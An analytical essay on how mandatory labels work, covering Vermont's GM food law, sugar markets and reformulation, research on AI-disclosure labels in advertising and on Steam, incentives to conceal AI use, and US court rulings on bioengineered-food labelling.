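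Thomas and colleagues chose Campbell's soup because the company had announced in January 2016 that it would label its GM products nationwide, which made them more confident that the cans carried the label. They compared Vermont with Oregon and Washington, where voters had narrowly rejected labelling, and avoided neighbouring states because people there shop in Vermont and see the same news. In *Consumer purchasing response to mandatory genetically engineered labeling* (2022), the published version, sales of the labelled soup fell by 5.9% in the single month Vermont's law was in force. Sales of products with a non-GMO label rose by 2.5% and sales of organic products by 1.7%, with larger increases in areas where fewer people had degrees. All three trends reversed after the federal law overrode Vermont's.

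The cans had the same label in all three states, so the label alone cannot explain why sales fell in Vermont. In Grow's *The Food Label Effect*, an article in a University of Wisconsin magazine, the economists attribute the fall to salience, meaning that coverage of the law drew Vermonters' attention to words that shoppers in Oregon could read just as easily. Adalja and colleagues also conclude that attention affects sales, but they find the effect before the labels arrived, while the soup study finds a further reaction in July 2016.

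The 5.9% figure is fragile, as the 2020 draft shows. The price of the soup fell in Oregon and Washington that summer, by about 2% in July and 8% in the following six weeks, while it rose by 2% to 3% in Vermont. Some of the apparent fall in Vermont's sales must therefore have come from cheaper soup in the other two states. Adjusting for price reduces the draft's estimate of the July fall from about 9% to about 5%, so the result depends heavily on whether the adjustment is right. For the later period, the draft, which followed soup sales only until mid-September 2016, finds that they stayed 4.5% below their starting point, whereas the published paper finds that they rose by 6% over the medium term.

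The studies also disagree about the years of debate before the labels appeared. In the draft, sales of non-GMO products fell by 3.5% in Vermont, relative to Oregon and Washington, after the governor signed the law. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Oregon and Washington had their own ballot campaigns in 2013 and 2014. If Adalja and colleagues are right that campaigns increase demand for non-GMO food, those states were poor examples of places without a campaign. The measures differ too, since Thomas and colleagues count units sold of each product and Adalja and colleagues use the non-GMO share of all cereal.

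The cereal and soup findings could both be true. A reaction that lasted four weeks would be diluted in a six-month average, and cereal buyers may have had better non-GMO alternatives than soup buyers. The highest published estimate of any effect is about 6% for one month, a small fraction of what shoppers' answers to researchers would suggest.

### What a null result can mean

Country-of-origin labels on meat revealed a similar gap between what people said and what they bought. People had said in surveys that they would pay extra for American meat, and from 2009 US law required shops to label beef, pork and chicken with the country of origin. In a 2013 paper, the agricultural economists Mykel Taylor and Glynn Tonsor examined supermarket sales and found no evidence that the rule had changed demand for the meat it covered. Congress repealed the rule for beef and pork in 2015, after a trade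 dispute with Canada and Mexico.

Flat sales in results like these could mean that nobody cares, that nobody saw the label, or that the people who care had already stopped buying the product.

In Vermont, it is much more plausible that few people saw the label than that buyers in general did not care. Only about a third of the Vermonters interviewed after the law took effect remembered seeing one. Adalja and colleagues describe the text as inconspicuous, and the manufacturers did not publicise it. The cereal data also count against indifference, because more people bought non-GMO cereal when the subject was in the news.

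Vermont had already tried compulsory labels in 1995 and 1996, when it required them for milk from cows treated with rBST, a genetically engineered growth hormone. The labels were small stickers explained by fliers posted nearby, and Pazuniak's review concludes that the scheme was too confusing to inform anyone. However, demand and prices rose when dairies voluntarily advertised milk as free of rBST, and "dolphin-safe" labels helped tuna sales recover after news that fishing fleets were killing dolphins. Sellers usually want shoppers to notice a voluntary label but not a compulsory one, so studies of voluntary labels are a poor guide to how strongly people will react to compulsory ones.

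Adalja and colleagues favour the remaining explanation, that shoppers who wanted to avoid GM ingredients already bought products with the non-GMO seal. In an article about their research, *Awareness, not mandatory GMO labels, shifts consumer preference*, Fleischman (2022) describes the response to Vermont's law as "a collective shrug of the shoulders" but stresses that people did care. People can care and still respond little to a compulsory label. Once most of those who care buy certified products, as in the break-even example, the label may be able to help only 1% of buyers. If a third of those buyers notice it, GM cereal loses one customer in 300, too few for a study of this kind to detect.

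The flat sales are consistent with either of these last two explanations. If people missed the label, a bigger one might help them, but if those who care have already stopped buying the product, it will mostly reach people who don't care. A better test would use a conspicuous notice on something that has no well-known absence label. Online advertisements made with AI come close to that.

### Clicks on AI-made advertisements

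Hyesoo Lee and Anindya Ghose of New York University, with two colleagues at Emory University, compared advertisements by human designers with ones that AI had edited or created from scratch. According to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*, the fully AI-generated ones got up to 19% more clicks than the human ones, but telling people about the AI cut clicks by 31.5%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that this drop is relative to unlabelled human advertisements, and that the test ran on Google's display network, which places banners on millions of websites and apps.

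The effect of a label should be measured against the same advertisement without it, and the loss is then larger than in a comparison with human-made advertisements. If a human-made advertisement gets 100 clicks, the unlabelled AI one gets up to 119 and the labelled one about 69. Assuming the figures refer to the same kind of advertisement, the label reduces clicks by up to 42%.

MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes another paper, by Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice, which combines data from Meta with experiments across eight studies. People took the AI label as a sign that the advertiser had made little effort, and assumed the product was poor too. The effect was stronger for handmade goods and weaker when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines. Click-through rates fell by 2.23 percentage points.

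Patil and Rice's estimate of a 2.23-point fall in click rates can't apply to ordinary banner advertising. *AI Disguise* covers more than 16 billion showings of display advertisements, which produced 116 million clicks, a rate of about 0.7%. A rate that low can't fall by 2.23 points, so the estimate must come from settings where people click far more often. Their work is probably a safer guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

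*AI Disguise* also finds that AI-generated images outperform human ones only if they don't "look like AI". Viewers responded worse to the ones that did, even without a label. A label should therefore hurt advertisements most when they would otherwise pass as human work.

The clicks suggest that many people care about AI when they see a notice, whatever they say in surveys. But someone who skips a banner gives up almost nothing, so even a slight dislike of AI is enough to lose the click, and an advertiser may lose far fewer sales than clicks.

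### From interest to purchase

In the best-known experiment on sales, reported by Xueming Luo and colleagues in 2019, an internet finance company phoned more than 6,200 customers with a sales offer, using either people or a chatbot. When customers did not know they were talking to a machine, the chatbot sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call cut its sales by almost 80%. Few of those customers would have had a fluent conversation with a machine before, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of how a public that now talks to chatbots every day would respond.

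*When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a more recent trial that followed customers from browsing to buying. It ran on a large online car marketplace in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025, and the average car cost about $62,000. The researchers randomly divided 152,634 users into seven groups of similar size. One group saw no summary of customer reviews. The other six saw a summary that listed either strengths and weaknesses or strengths alone, with no source, a note crediting a human editor or a note crediting AI.

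| Summary shown | Source given | Requests for a dealer appointment | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human editor | 1,709 | 97 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 1,768 | 87 |

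On the balanced summaries, the AI label raised appointment requests by about a quarter and cut purchases by almost half. Choi and colleagues think people trusted the AI summary more because they assumed it drew on a large number of reviews. In their view, the strengths then made a car seem worth a visit, but the weaknesses looked too serious to ignore when it was time to pay. Both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this explanation.

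If that is right, the fall in sales was not a label penalty. The notice described the summary, not the car, and it seems to have made people believe criticism they would otherwise have discounted. The marketplace lost sales, but some customers may have avoided an expensive mistake. Choi and colleagues warn regulators that blanket mandates may hurt platforms, which is a fair reading of the sales figures but leaves out any benefit to buyers.

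The gap between 38 and 70 purchases is unlikely to be due to chance, but the numbers are too small to measure it precisely. The researchers also suggest that an AI label on the summaries without weaknesses increased purchases, but the counts of 87 with the label and 85 without it don't support that.

Comparable evidence on music is hard to find, and the way streaming services use labels will make it hard to produce. Spotify by default stops recommending artists with its "AI Persona" badge, so a fall in plays could mean that the badge put listeners off or that Spotify did not recommend the song to them.

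### Review scores on Steam

Games are the one market where sale pages have carried compulsory AI notices for almost three years. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) reports that many developers complain the label attracts negative reviews however good the game is and however little AI they used. Developers who disclose AI audio get no credit for it when players see signs of undisclosed AI in the pictures.

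*Steam AI Disclosure Linked to Fewer Positive Reviews* (Chen, 2026) reports that games with an AI notice have fewer positive reviews on average than games without one. But the two groups contain different kinds of game. By October 2026, nearly half of new releases carried the notice, up from 1.7% in January 2024, and small studios accounted for most of the rise. Games with fewer than 10 reviews were more likely to disclose AI, and games with more than 1,000 were less likely.

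A difference in budgets alone could produce a gap in scores. Suppose that well-funded games average 85% positive reviews, low-budget games average 70%, and the notice affects neither. If 60% of games with a notice are low-budget, compared with 30% of games without one, the games with a notice will average 76% and the others 80.5%. A developer comparing these averages would blame the notice for a gap that comes entirely from budgets.

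Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, find no such gap. In a subsample whose notices they verified, the median game that disclosed AI had 85.9% positive reviews, which they describe as typical of Steam's catalogue. Both authors have founded companies in the business, and Madanamootoo's sells AI planning tools to game developers, so they have an interest in this result. But the difference between their result and Chen's could easily come from how each study selected its games.

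In *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026) counted words such as "AI-generated", "stolen", "soulless" and "lazy" in negative reviews. The rate was 22.3% for games with an AI notice and 17.2% for games without one. The confidence interval for this difference of five percentage points runs from minus three to plus thirteen, so the true difference could be zero. The comparison rests on 70 games with a notice and only 19 without one. Players also called games lazy long before generative AI. Wiesinger and colleagues claim only a correlation, and they did not control for game quality.

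Steam lets only players who have a game review it, so a game's review score leaves out the people who matter most here, the 8% of players in Carless's survey who said they would refuse to buy a game with an AI notice. If the notice puts them off buying, it could even raise the score, because the remaining buyers mind AI less.

Valve may have unintentionally created a better test when it narrowed its AI disclosure form in January 2026. Developers who had used AI only for tasks such as coding could then remove the notice without changing their games. If sales of those games rose relative to sales of games that kept the notice, removing it would be the most likely cause.

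## How producers respond to a labelling rule

Vermont's GM label had little effect on what shoppers bought, but it seems to have cut the price of American beet sugar by about 13%. Food makers had to decide how to respond months before labelled packets went on sale, without knowing how shoppers would react. Many changed their recipes because they feared a bad reaction. A labelling rule can therefore change a market even if shoppers ignore the label.

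A producer facing a new labelling rule can label the product, reformulate it to avoid the label, stop selling it where the rule applies, hide that it needs a label, or campaign against the rule. Carter and Schaefer (2018) explain in *Impacts of Mandatory GE Food Labeling* that the choice between labelling and reformulating depends on how many customers would still buy the labelled product and on the costs of switching ingredients and of complying with the rule.

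Suppose a firm sells $100 million of cake mix a year, earns 25 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales, and spends $3 million on sugar from GM beet. If cane sugar costs 16% more, switching to it costs $480,000 a year. A label that cut sales by 2% would cut profit by $500,000, so the firm should reformulate if it expects to lose that much. Since polls find that nine in ten people want GM labels, few executives would count on losing less than 2% of sales.

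### Changing the packet for one small state

In early 2016, Campbell's, General Mills, Kellogg's, Mars and ConAgra announced that they would print Vermont's GM notice on packets sold across the country, although the state has only about 0.2% of the US population. PepsiCo added the notice to some products with less publicity. General Mills said that it could not label food for a single state without significantly raising costs.

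Most food makers supply several states from one factory, so a shop in Vermont could easily end up with a box meant for New Hampshire. The manufacturer would still have been liable, at up to $1,000 a day for each product, and customers could have sued without showing that the mistake had harmed them. A company with 50 mislabelled products on Vermont's shelves could have owed $1.5 million after a month.

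Some producers considered leaving part of the market instead. Coca-Cola warned that some of its slower-selling drinks might be temporarily unavailable in Vermont. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, which represented the large food companies, sued the state in 2014 and lobbied Congress to override its labelling law. Carter and Schaefer think that manufacturers at first put off changing their ingredients because they hoped Congress would override the law. Congress did so in July 2016, after many of them had already paid for new labels and recipes.

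### Sugar from beet and sugar from cane

Almost all American sugar beet is genetically modified and sugar cane is not, but the refined sugar from both is chemically identical. Beet supplies about 58% of the sugar produced in the United States. In late 2015 and early 2016, Campbell's, ConAgra, General Mills, Hershey, Kellogg's and others announced they would switch from beet to cane. Several of them gave Vermont's labelling law and the lack of a federal one as the main reason.

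Between 2008 and 2015, the prices of refined beet and cane sugar never differed by more than 2 cents a pound. From early 2016 the gap grew to as much as 7.9 cents, or 27%. Carter and Schaefer used two statistical tests to find the month when the relationship between the two prices most likely changed. One test gave July 2016, when Vermont's law took effect, and the other gave May.

To work out what sugar would have cost without the law, they used the world price, which a rule in Vermont could hardly affect. American prices had followed it closely before July 2016, so they projected that relationship over the next 12 months. Without the law, a pound of refined sugar would have cost about 35.0 cents. With it, cane sugar cost 35.4 cents, a rise of 1%, and beet sugar cost 30.5 cents, a fall of 12.8%. (The accepted manuscript gives the first two prices the other way round, but only this order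 fits its percentages.)

Government quotas help to explain why the effect on the price was so large. The United States limits how much sugar its processors may sell at home and how much may be imported. World prices were lower, so beet processors could not gain by exporting and had to cut their prices until the remaining buyers took all their sugar. Domestic deliveries of beet sugar rose that year, partly because of a good harvest. Americans therefore ate at least as much sugar from GM beet as before, though in different products.

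Beet processors lost about $435 million in those 12 months, or roughly $700 for every resident of Vermont. Cane refiners gained only about $40 million, and cane growers probably gained nothing, because the price of raw cane sugar did not rise with the price of refined. Much of the difference was a transfer to food companies that kept buying beet sugar at a discount, and they may have passed some of the saving on to their customers. The waste was the cost of changing recipes, reprinting packets and keeping identical sugars apart.

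The estimate for beet is firmer than the one for cane. In other versions of the calculation, the beet discount ranges from 10% to 16%, while the cane premium ranges from 1% to 13%. The 13% comes from allowing for limits on Mexican sugar that began in December 2015, and it would make the cane refiners' gain more than ten times as large. Vermont's law may not have caused all of the price changes. Brands that wanted a voluntary non-GMO seal also needed cane sugar, and some would have switched without any law.

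The gap persisted after Vermont's law ended, at least until December 2017, when the data end. Carter and Schaefer suggest a brand that had switched to cane could not easily switch back. The saving on each packet would be small, customers might see the change as a cut in quality, and campaigners would object. A rule that lasted four weeks could therefore affect what companies bought for much longer.

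### When shops decide for their customers

Retailers can also avoid a label by refusing to stock the products that need one. Europe's GM rules were meant to let shoppers choose, but most supermarket chains removed that choice. Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling a cheap, clearly labelled GM tomato purée in Britain in 1996, and it sold well until they withdrew it in 1999. The British chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food in 1998. The following year Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, Carrefour and several other chains worked together to find non-GM supplies.

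In a 2003 article, Colin Carter and Guillaume Gruère argued that compulsory GM labelling failed to provide the choice it promised. Processors and shops that expected customers to avoid labelled food removed the GM ingredients, so shoppers found almost nothing with a GM label. People who would have accepted GM food at a lower price, the largest group in the Grenoble auctions, lost that option.

A supermarket has good reason to side with customers who object to GM food. It gains little from a customer who saves a few pence on GM tomato purée, but it loses all of an objector's weekly shopping if they are angry enough to leave. Chains that market themselves on quality have even more to lose, and Carter and Schaefer name Whole Foods and Trader Joe's as American chains that might not stock labelled products for this reason.

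Labelling was only one cause of the withdrawal. British shoppers had recently lived through the BSE ("mad cow disease") scandal, and newspapers campaigned hard against GM food in early 1999. The tomato purée had carried a label for three years without much trouble, so publicity probably did more damage than the label. However, a compulsory label makes it easier for campaigners to find the products they want removed.

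### When reformulation is the point

American food makers also changed their recipes in the 2000s because of a label, and the public benefited. Artificial trans fat, which comes from partially hydrogenated vegetable oil, raises the risk of heart disease. From January 2006, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required nutrition panels on packaged food to state the amount of trans fat. Manufacturers of margarine, biscuits and crisps replaced much of it. The FDA later estimated that Americans' average trans fat intake had fallen by 78% between 2003 and 2012.

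The label cannot take all the credit, because New York City restricted trans fat in restaurants during the same period and bad publicity gave companies another reason to drop it. But reformulation has an advantage over informing shoppers, since it also protects people who never look at the panel. In the break-even calculation, a label helps only buyers who notice it and then switch. When the producer switches, everyone who eats the product benefits. (In 2015 the FDA decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognised as safe, and it gave companies three years to remove them from most food.)

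Biscuit makers dropped trans fat and soup makers dropped beet sugar for the same reason: to protect sales by avoiding an unwelcome line on the packet. Dropping trans fat removed something harmful. Dropping beet sugar only replaced it with identical sugar and, because of the quotas, did not even reduce the amount of GM beet that farmers grew. Reformulation is therefore a benefit of a labelling rule when the labelled thing does harm, and a drawback otherwise.

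AI labels can lead producers to make changes that help consumers, or changes that mostly raise prices. If a label leads a political campaign to drop a fabricated video of its opponent, voters are better off whether or not they would have noticed the label. If it leads a small studio to pay an artist for background textures that players barely look at, the game costs more and looks much the same. The extra money goes to the artist, though, and some players want that. Unlike a pound of cane sugar, a song with a human singer is different to listeners who care who is singing. The studio might also cancel the game because it can't afford the artist, which would benefit nobody.

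### Steam's AI notice

On Steam, the notice does not seem to have deterred many developers from using AI. 松本's *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (2026), an article on a Japanese trade site, reports a Reddit user's count of the AI flags in Steam's data for about 63,600 games released since January 2024. The share of new games with a notice was 1.7% in January 2024, 26.4% in October 2025 and 49.9% in October 2026. In November 2026 it reached 53%, or 2,790 of 5,253 new games, according to Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026).

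Two other counts give similar yearly figures, one by the tracking site SteamDB, reported in GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, and one in GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*.

| Share of new games with an AI notice | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit user's count | 13.2% | 24.0% | 40.1% |
| SteamDB | 12.0% | 22.1% | 41.7% |
| GaugeDB | 11.2% | 20.1% | 41.0% |

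The share of new Steam games that disclose AI use grew about sevenfold between February 2024 and October 2026, when it reached nearly half. The pseudonymous analyst fragwyz checked 53,597 games in *Three years of AI on Steam* and found that the share had jumped to about 7% in that first February. The usual comparison starts from January's 1.7%, which exaggerates the growth to about thirtyfold. Valve introduced the disclosure form that month, so few of January's games could have filled it in.

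Developers probably fear the notice less than food makers feared Vermont's because most of them have little to lose. By fragwyz's rough estimate, the median game with any reviews earns about $300. In Carless's survey, 8% of players said they would refuse to buy a game with a notice. Losing that share of sales would cost the median game $24, far less than hiring an artist. A game that earns $50 million would lose $4 million, enough to pay for a good deal of human art.

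The Reddit count fits this reasoning. Among games released in 2026, 47% of those with fewer than 10 reviews carried the notice, compared with 14% of those with at least 1,000. But big studios already employ artists, so fear of the notice is not the only possible explanation.

### The "Scarlet Letter" dispute

The best-known opponent of the notice is Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*. In June 2026 he called Valve's policy "really irresponsible" and said it made success much harder for developers (Koselke, 2026, *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*). He compared the notice to the scarlet letter that an adulteress must wear in Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel. He later argued that the notice leads players to link AI with bad games, which is unfair to studios that use it well (GamesRadar+, *Epic Games' Tim Sweeney says Steam's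 AI disclosure is "unfair to developers"*).

Sweeney has a commercial interest in the matter because Epic runs a store that competes with Steam. Hunt (2026), in *Epic Games CEO says Steam's AI disclosures are a "Scarlet Letter"*, thinks Sweeney makes some good points but notes that he is also behind the AI features of Unreal Engine 6, Epic's software for building games.

Some figures are consistent with his complaint. According to fragwyz, games with a notice reach 100 reviews only about 55% as often as games released in the same month without one. But small budgets could explain this gap, as they could the gap in review scores, and it has stayed about the same for two years. Well-known games such as *Arc Raiders*, *Crimson Desert* and *NBA 2K27* also carry the notice.

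Sweeney's argument about fairness is stronger. Output Lag points out that a disclosure can refer to anything from a single AI-made texture to a game built mostly from generated material. In the Reddit count, 63% of disclosures mentioned art, 30% text or translation and 21% music. However, 8% of the games had used AI only on the store page, so a player who skips every game with a notice will miss some that contain no AI-made material.

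Developers can reduce this problem because they write the notice themselves. fragwyz compared 138 games that had at least 1,000 reviews with 400 that had failed. The successful games had longer notices, with a median of 22 words against 13. Their notices were also more likely to play down the AI with words such as "assist" or "supplementary" (59% against 41%) and to assure players that people had checked the results (21% against 12%). This suggests that the studios with most to lose do worry about the notice. Such wording also makes it harder for players to tell a small use of AI from a large one that the studio has described carefully.

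Other people in the industry defend disclosure. The developer Mike Bithell and the composer Joris de Man say that players should be told about AI use, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). The Daily Perspective's *Game Developers Want Stronger AI Disclosure Rules on Steam, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that 88.4% of industry workers in one survey wanted Steam to require disclosure of all generative AI use, which would go further than Valve's present form. Artists, writers and composers who compete with AI stand to gain from a label on it, much as cane refiners gained from a label on beet sugar.

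A few studios have publicly renounced generative AI. Larian, which made *Baldur's Gate 3*, ruled it out even for concept art after a backlash over its use of AI tools in early work on its next game, according to PCGamesN. Valve's form asks about "AI to generate content for the game", its store page or its marketing, so concept art that stays inside the studio would probably not have needed a notice. Larian was responding to its fans rather than to the rule. A studio with a large and vocal following may worry more about an argument over AI than about a notice on its store page.

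### Who hides, and when honesty pays

In a 2026 survey, half of adults said they would publish work made mainly by AI without saying so. People don't always do what they tell pollsters, but a label depends on the producer's honesty when nobody else can check how the product was made. Steam's figures cover only what developers declare. Using archived copies of store pages, fragwyz found that 22% of the higher-earning games with an AI notice had added it after release. *Crime Scene Cleaner* added its notice 20 months after release. Many of these additions came around January 2026, when Valve rewrote its rules. Some studios may have been hiding their AI use until then, while others may have misunderstood the old form or added AI material in an update.

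In the model by Wu and colleagues, creators choose whether to use AI and whether to disclose it. Which creators have a reason to hide their AI use depends mainly on two fractions. The credibility discount, f, is the share of an item's value that viewers still see in it once it carries an AI label, so f is low when the audience is hostile to AI. The trust penalty, k, is the share of the remaining value that survives if the platform catches a creator who did not disclose. Despite their names, both are shares that the creator keeps.

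Let v be the value of the AI-made item without a label, β the chance that the platform detects it, and p the fine for concealment. A creator who discloses brings in f·v. One who conceals brings in the full v if the platform misses it and f·k·v − p if the platform catches it. Disclosure therefore pays better when

f·v ≥ β(f·k·v − p) + (1 − β)v

For example, suppose a video earns $1,000, whether it was made by a person or by AI. The platform keeps 30% of the revenue, and the video costs $500 to make by hand and $200 to make with AI. Take the paper's illustrative values of 60% for β and 80% for k. The fine comes out of the video's revenue before the platform takes its cut. The creator's expected profit is then:

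| Strategy | Hostile audience (f = 30%) | Doubtful audience (f = 60%) | Relaxed audience (f = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| AI, disclosed | $10 | $220 | $430 |
| AI, concealed, no fine | $181 | $282 | $382 |
| AI, concealed, $200 fine | $97 | $198 | $298 |

Creators whose audiences are hostile to AI do the work by hand. Those whose audiences are relaxed about AI use it and disclose it, even if there is no fine for hiding it. Creators whose audiences fall between the two use AI and hide it until the fine makes honesty more profitable.

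Without a fine, disclosing AI use is better for creators than concealing it only if their viewers would still value the item at 77% or more of its original value after learning that AI was used. If audiences are spread evenly between complete hostility to AI and complete indifference, as the model assumes, 36% of creators avoid AI, 41% conceal it and 23% disclose it. A fine of about $171 is enough to stop the concealment. About half of the creators who had concealed their AI use then disclose it, and the other half go back to working by hand.

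All this depends on how often concealment is detected. Wu and colleagues consider only detectors that are right more than half the time, but the same arithmetic applies to worse ones. At a detection rate of 60%, a fine of about $150 makes the creator with the doubtful audience prefer disclosing to concealing. At 10%, the fine would have to be nearly $3,500, more than three times what the video earns.

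No fine will deter creators from hiding their use of AI if the platform never catches anyone. The creator with the doubtful audience then makes $500 by hiding the AI and $220 by disclosing it, so a conscientious creator loses $280 that a dishonest one keeps. Making the notice more prominent or more alarming would lower f and increase this loss.

A poor detector also causes trouble for creators who do not use AI. The model assumes that the software is equally accurate for human and AI work, so at 60% accuracy it would wrongly flag 40% of human-made videos. Wu and colleagues remove this problem by assuming that those creators can appeal at no cost and always win. In practice, a musician may lose a week's plays while she proves that she sang her own song, and a heavier fine for concealment would also increase what she could lose.

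The EU, China and California now require hidden marks in AI-generated files. These could improve detection, because software would check for a mark rather than estimate how human the work seems. This won't work if someone strips the mark or uses a generator that never adds one. The people who do this will mostly be those with the most to gain from hiding their use of AI, including anyone making a fake meant to deceive.

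## What must be labelled, and what a missing label implies

Producers can fully comply with a labelling rule and still leave the public uninformed. Rule-makers must decide how much GM material or AI work triggers a label, what evidence settles a dispute, and where the label must appear. The American rule for GM food has had problems on all three points, and the courts' objections to it also apply to AI labels.

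### Sugar, oil and the word "contains"

The national GM labelling law that Congress passed in 2016 defined bioengineered food as food that "contains genetic material" altered in a laboratory in a way that conventional breeding or nature could not have achieved. Refining removes almost all the DNA from beet sugar and soybean oil. The Department of Agriculture excluded such foods in 2018, arguing that a food does not contain altered genetic material if nobody can detect any.

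A company could prove this in any of three ways. It could keep records showing that the crop was not GM, test the food itself, or use a refining process that earlier tests had shown to leave nothing detectable. If it relied on the refining process, it did not have to test later batches unless it significantly changed the process.

Food shops and campaign groups, including Natural Grocers and the Center for Food Safety, sued the department in July 2020. Beet sugar growers and processors joined the case on the department's side, presumably because the switch to cane had hurt their business in 2016.

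On 31 October 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, rejected the exemption in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025). It reasoned that a substance can be present in amounts that a particular test misses. Suppose a test finds altered DNA only above one part in 1,000, and a bottle of oil holds one part in 10,000. The department would treat the oil as containing none, while the court would hold that it contains some, as a better test would show. The judges noted that the department had conceded the point in its own rule by recognising that some tests might not be "sufficiently sensitive", a phrase the rule never defined.

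The plaintiffs wanted a label on every food made from GM crops, and the court refused that too. The law lets the department decide how much altered material a food may contain before it needs a label. The department could set that limit at the smallest amount a given test can detect and exempt everything below it. But it had used this power only to allow up to 5% accidental GM material in each ingredient, and American courts can uphold a rule only for the reasons the agency gave when making it. The exemption therefore failed because of the department's justification, and the department could try again with a better one. The lawyers Patel and Luo note in *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* that a revised standard could produce results similar to the current ones.

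On 3 August 2026 a district court ruled that the exemption will lapse on 1 January 2028, whether or not the department has replaced it (law firm Wiley, *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*, 2026). Companies may follow the 2018 rule until then. The department planned to propose a new definition in the summer of 2026. *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling* (Zimmerman, 2026) reported that products reliant on highly refined corn oil or sugar cannot be exempt, but that will be true only if the department sets no new threshold.

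### A threshold has to fit the reason for the label

A shopper who worries about eating altered DNA has little use for a label on refined sugar from a genetically modified crop, because the sugar contains almost no DNA. A shopper who objects to seed companies' power over farmers has the same objection to that sugar as to fresh genetically modified sweetcorn. A threshold based on traces of altered DNA is therefore enough for the first shopper but not the second. The EU's rule, which follows the crop through the supply chain, works for both but requires more record-keeping.

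AI-assisted work raises the same difficulty. A game studio may generate concept art with AI and have an artist paint the final scenery from it. A novelist may take her plot from a chatbot and write every sentence herself. No detector could find AI in the finished scenery or book, because none is left. Valve's narrowed form for Steam covers only material that players consume, so the scenery would need no notice. The novel could carry the Authors Guild's mark.

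Valve's test resembles the Department of Agriculture's, because both depend on what remains in the finished product. It helps players who dislike the look of AI art, but not those who object to artists losing work, since AI concept art that doesn't appear in the game may still have replaced an artist. This may be why most of the players Carless surveyed also wanted to be told about AI programming tools. Valve's test is easier to check, because players can sometimes spot generated art in a game. Nobody outside the studio can spot AI concept art, so a broader rule would rest entirely on the developer's word.

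For factual writing, the most useful threshold for labelling may be whether AI added any claims. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) used AI to alter real posts and showed them to readers without labels. Readers did not trust the altered posts less by default. But prompts that added new content could make a post seem more credible even though nobody had verified the addition, and readers could not tell where the added material came from. Restyling a paragraph does not create this problem. The EU's exemption for AI text that a responsible editor has reviewed comes close to this distinction, though an outsider can't see whether the editor checked the substance.

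Food's percentage thresholds don't work well for creative work. Five per cent of a 90,000-word novel is 4,500 words, which could be the whole last chapter. The food thresholds also allow for accidents, such as pollen blowing in from the next field, but an AI-written chapter rarely gets into a novel by accident.

### Labels that shoppers never see

Food companies that disclosed GM ingredients through a QR code had to print the instruction "Scan here for more food information" and a telephone number with the code. Neither mentions genetic engineering, so shoppers could not tell from them that the code disclosed GM ingredients.

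Congress had suspected that this would not work and ordered a study. The department concluded from the study that digital links would not give shoppers enough access to the information "under ordinary shopping conditions at this time". The law then required it to offer comparable alternatives. It added a text-message option but kept the QR codes, saying it had no authority to remove them. The district court held both options unlawful but left them in place, and the Ninth Circuit ordered the district court to strike them down. Both options lapse on 1 January 2028, along with the refined-food exemption, and the court refused the department's request to keep them until 2029.

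The plaintiffs lost their challenge to the wording. They wanted terms that shoppers already knew, such as "GMO" or "genetically engineered". The appeals court found "bioengineered" a reasonable choice because Congress had used it, a single term would avoid confusion, and the department could educate people who did not recognise it. The ruling settles the legal question, but a shopper who has avoided "GMOs" for twenty years could read "bioengineered" on a packet and not connect the two.

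AI notices can be just as easy to miss. Irfan (2026), in *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise*, points out that YouTube often put its disclosure in the expanded description, which many viewers never open. He proposes that regulators make platforms test their labels on ordinary people and report how many could explain the label in plain language, how often it led them to a wrong conclusion, and whether it worked for screen-reader users. These tests are more useful than checking whether a label exists. The 2018 food rule would have failed the first one, since regulators already knew that shoppers could not easily reach the information.

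Irfan also expects people to stop noticing AI labels once they are everywhere, as many did with cookie banners. His evidence is about the banners, which interrupt people and require a click, so it is uncertain how quickly people would stop noticing a label that does neither. If he is right, people will stop reading labels at about the same time as the labels become less informative.

### When nearly everything carries the label

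A label that appears on every item tells a reader nothing about any of them. Information theory gives a way to measure how close a label is to that point. The unit is the bit, which is the amount you learn from the result of a fair coin toss. If a share p of items carries an accurate yes-or-no label, the average information per item, called the entropy, is

H = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

This average is 1 bit at p = 50%, 0.72 bits at 80%, and 0.29 bits at 95%. At 95%, seeing the label gives a reader only 0.07 bits, because the reader expected it anyway. A missing label, which occurs on one item in 20, gives 4.3 bits.

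Steam's notice has become more informative as AI has spread. In 2024, about 13% of new games carried it, and it conveyed 0.56 bits of information per game. In November 2026, 53% did, and it conveyed almost exactly 1 bit. The notice is most informative when half of games carry it, so any further rise will make it less informative. Books may have reached the same point. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites an estimate that more than half of new releases on Amazon in 2025 contained AI text, though such estimates depend on detectors that vary in accuracy.

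The formula assumes that readers know how common the labelled thing is, but many don't. In 2013 most Americans did not know that shops sold GM food, and someone who thought GM maize was rare would have learned a lot from the first few labelled packets. After that she would have known it was common, and further labels would have added little.

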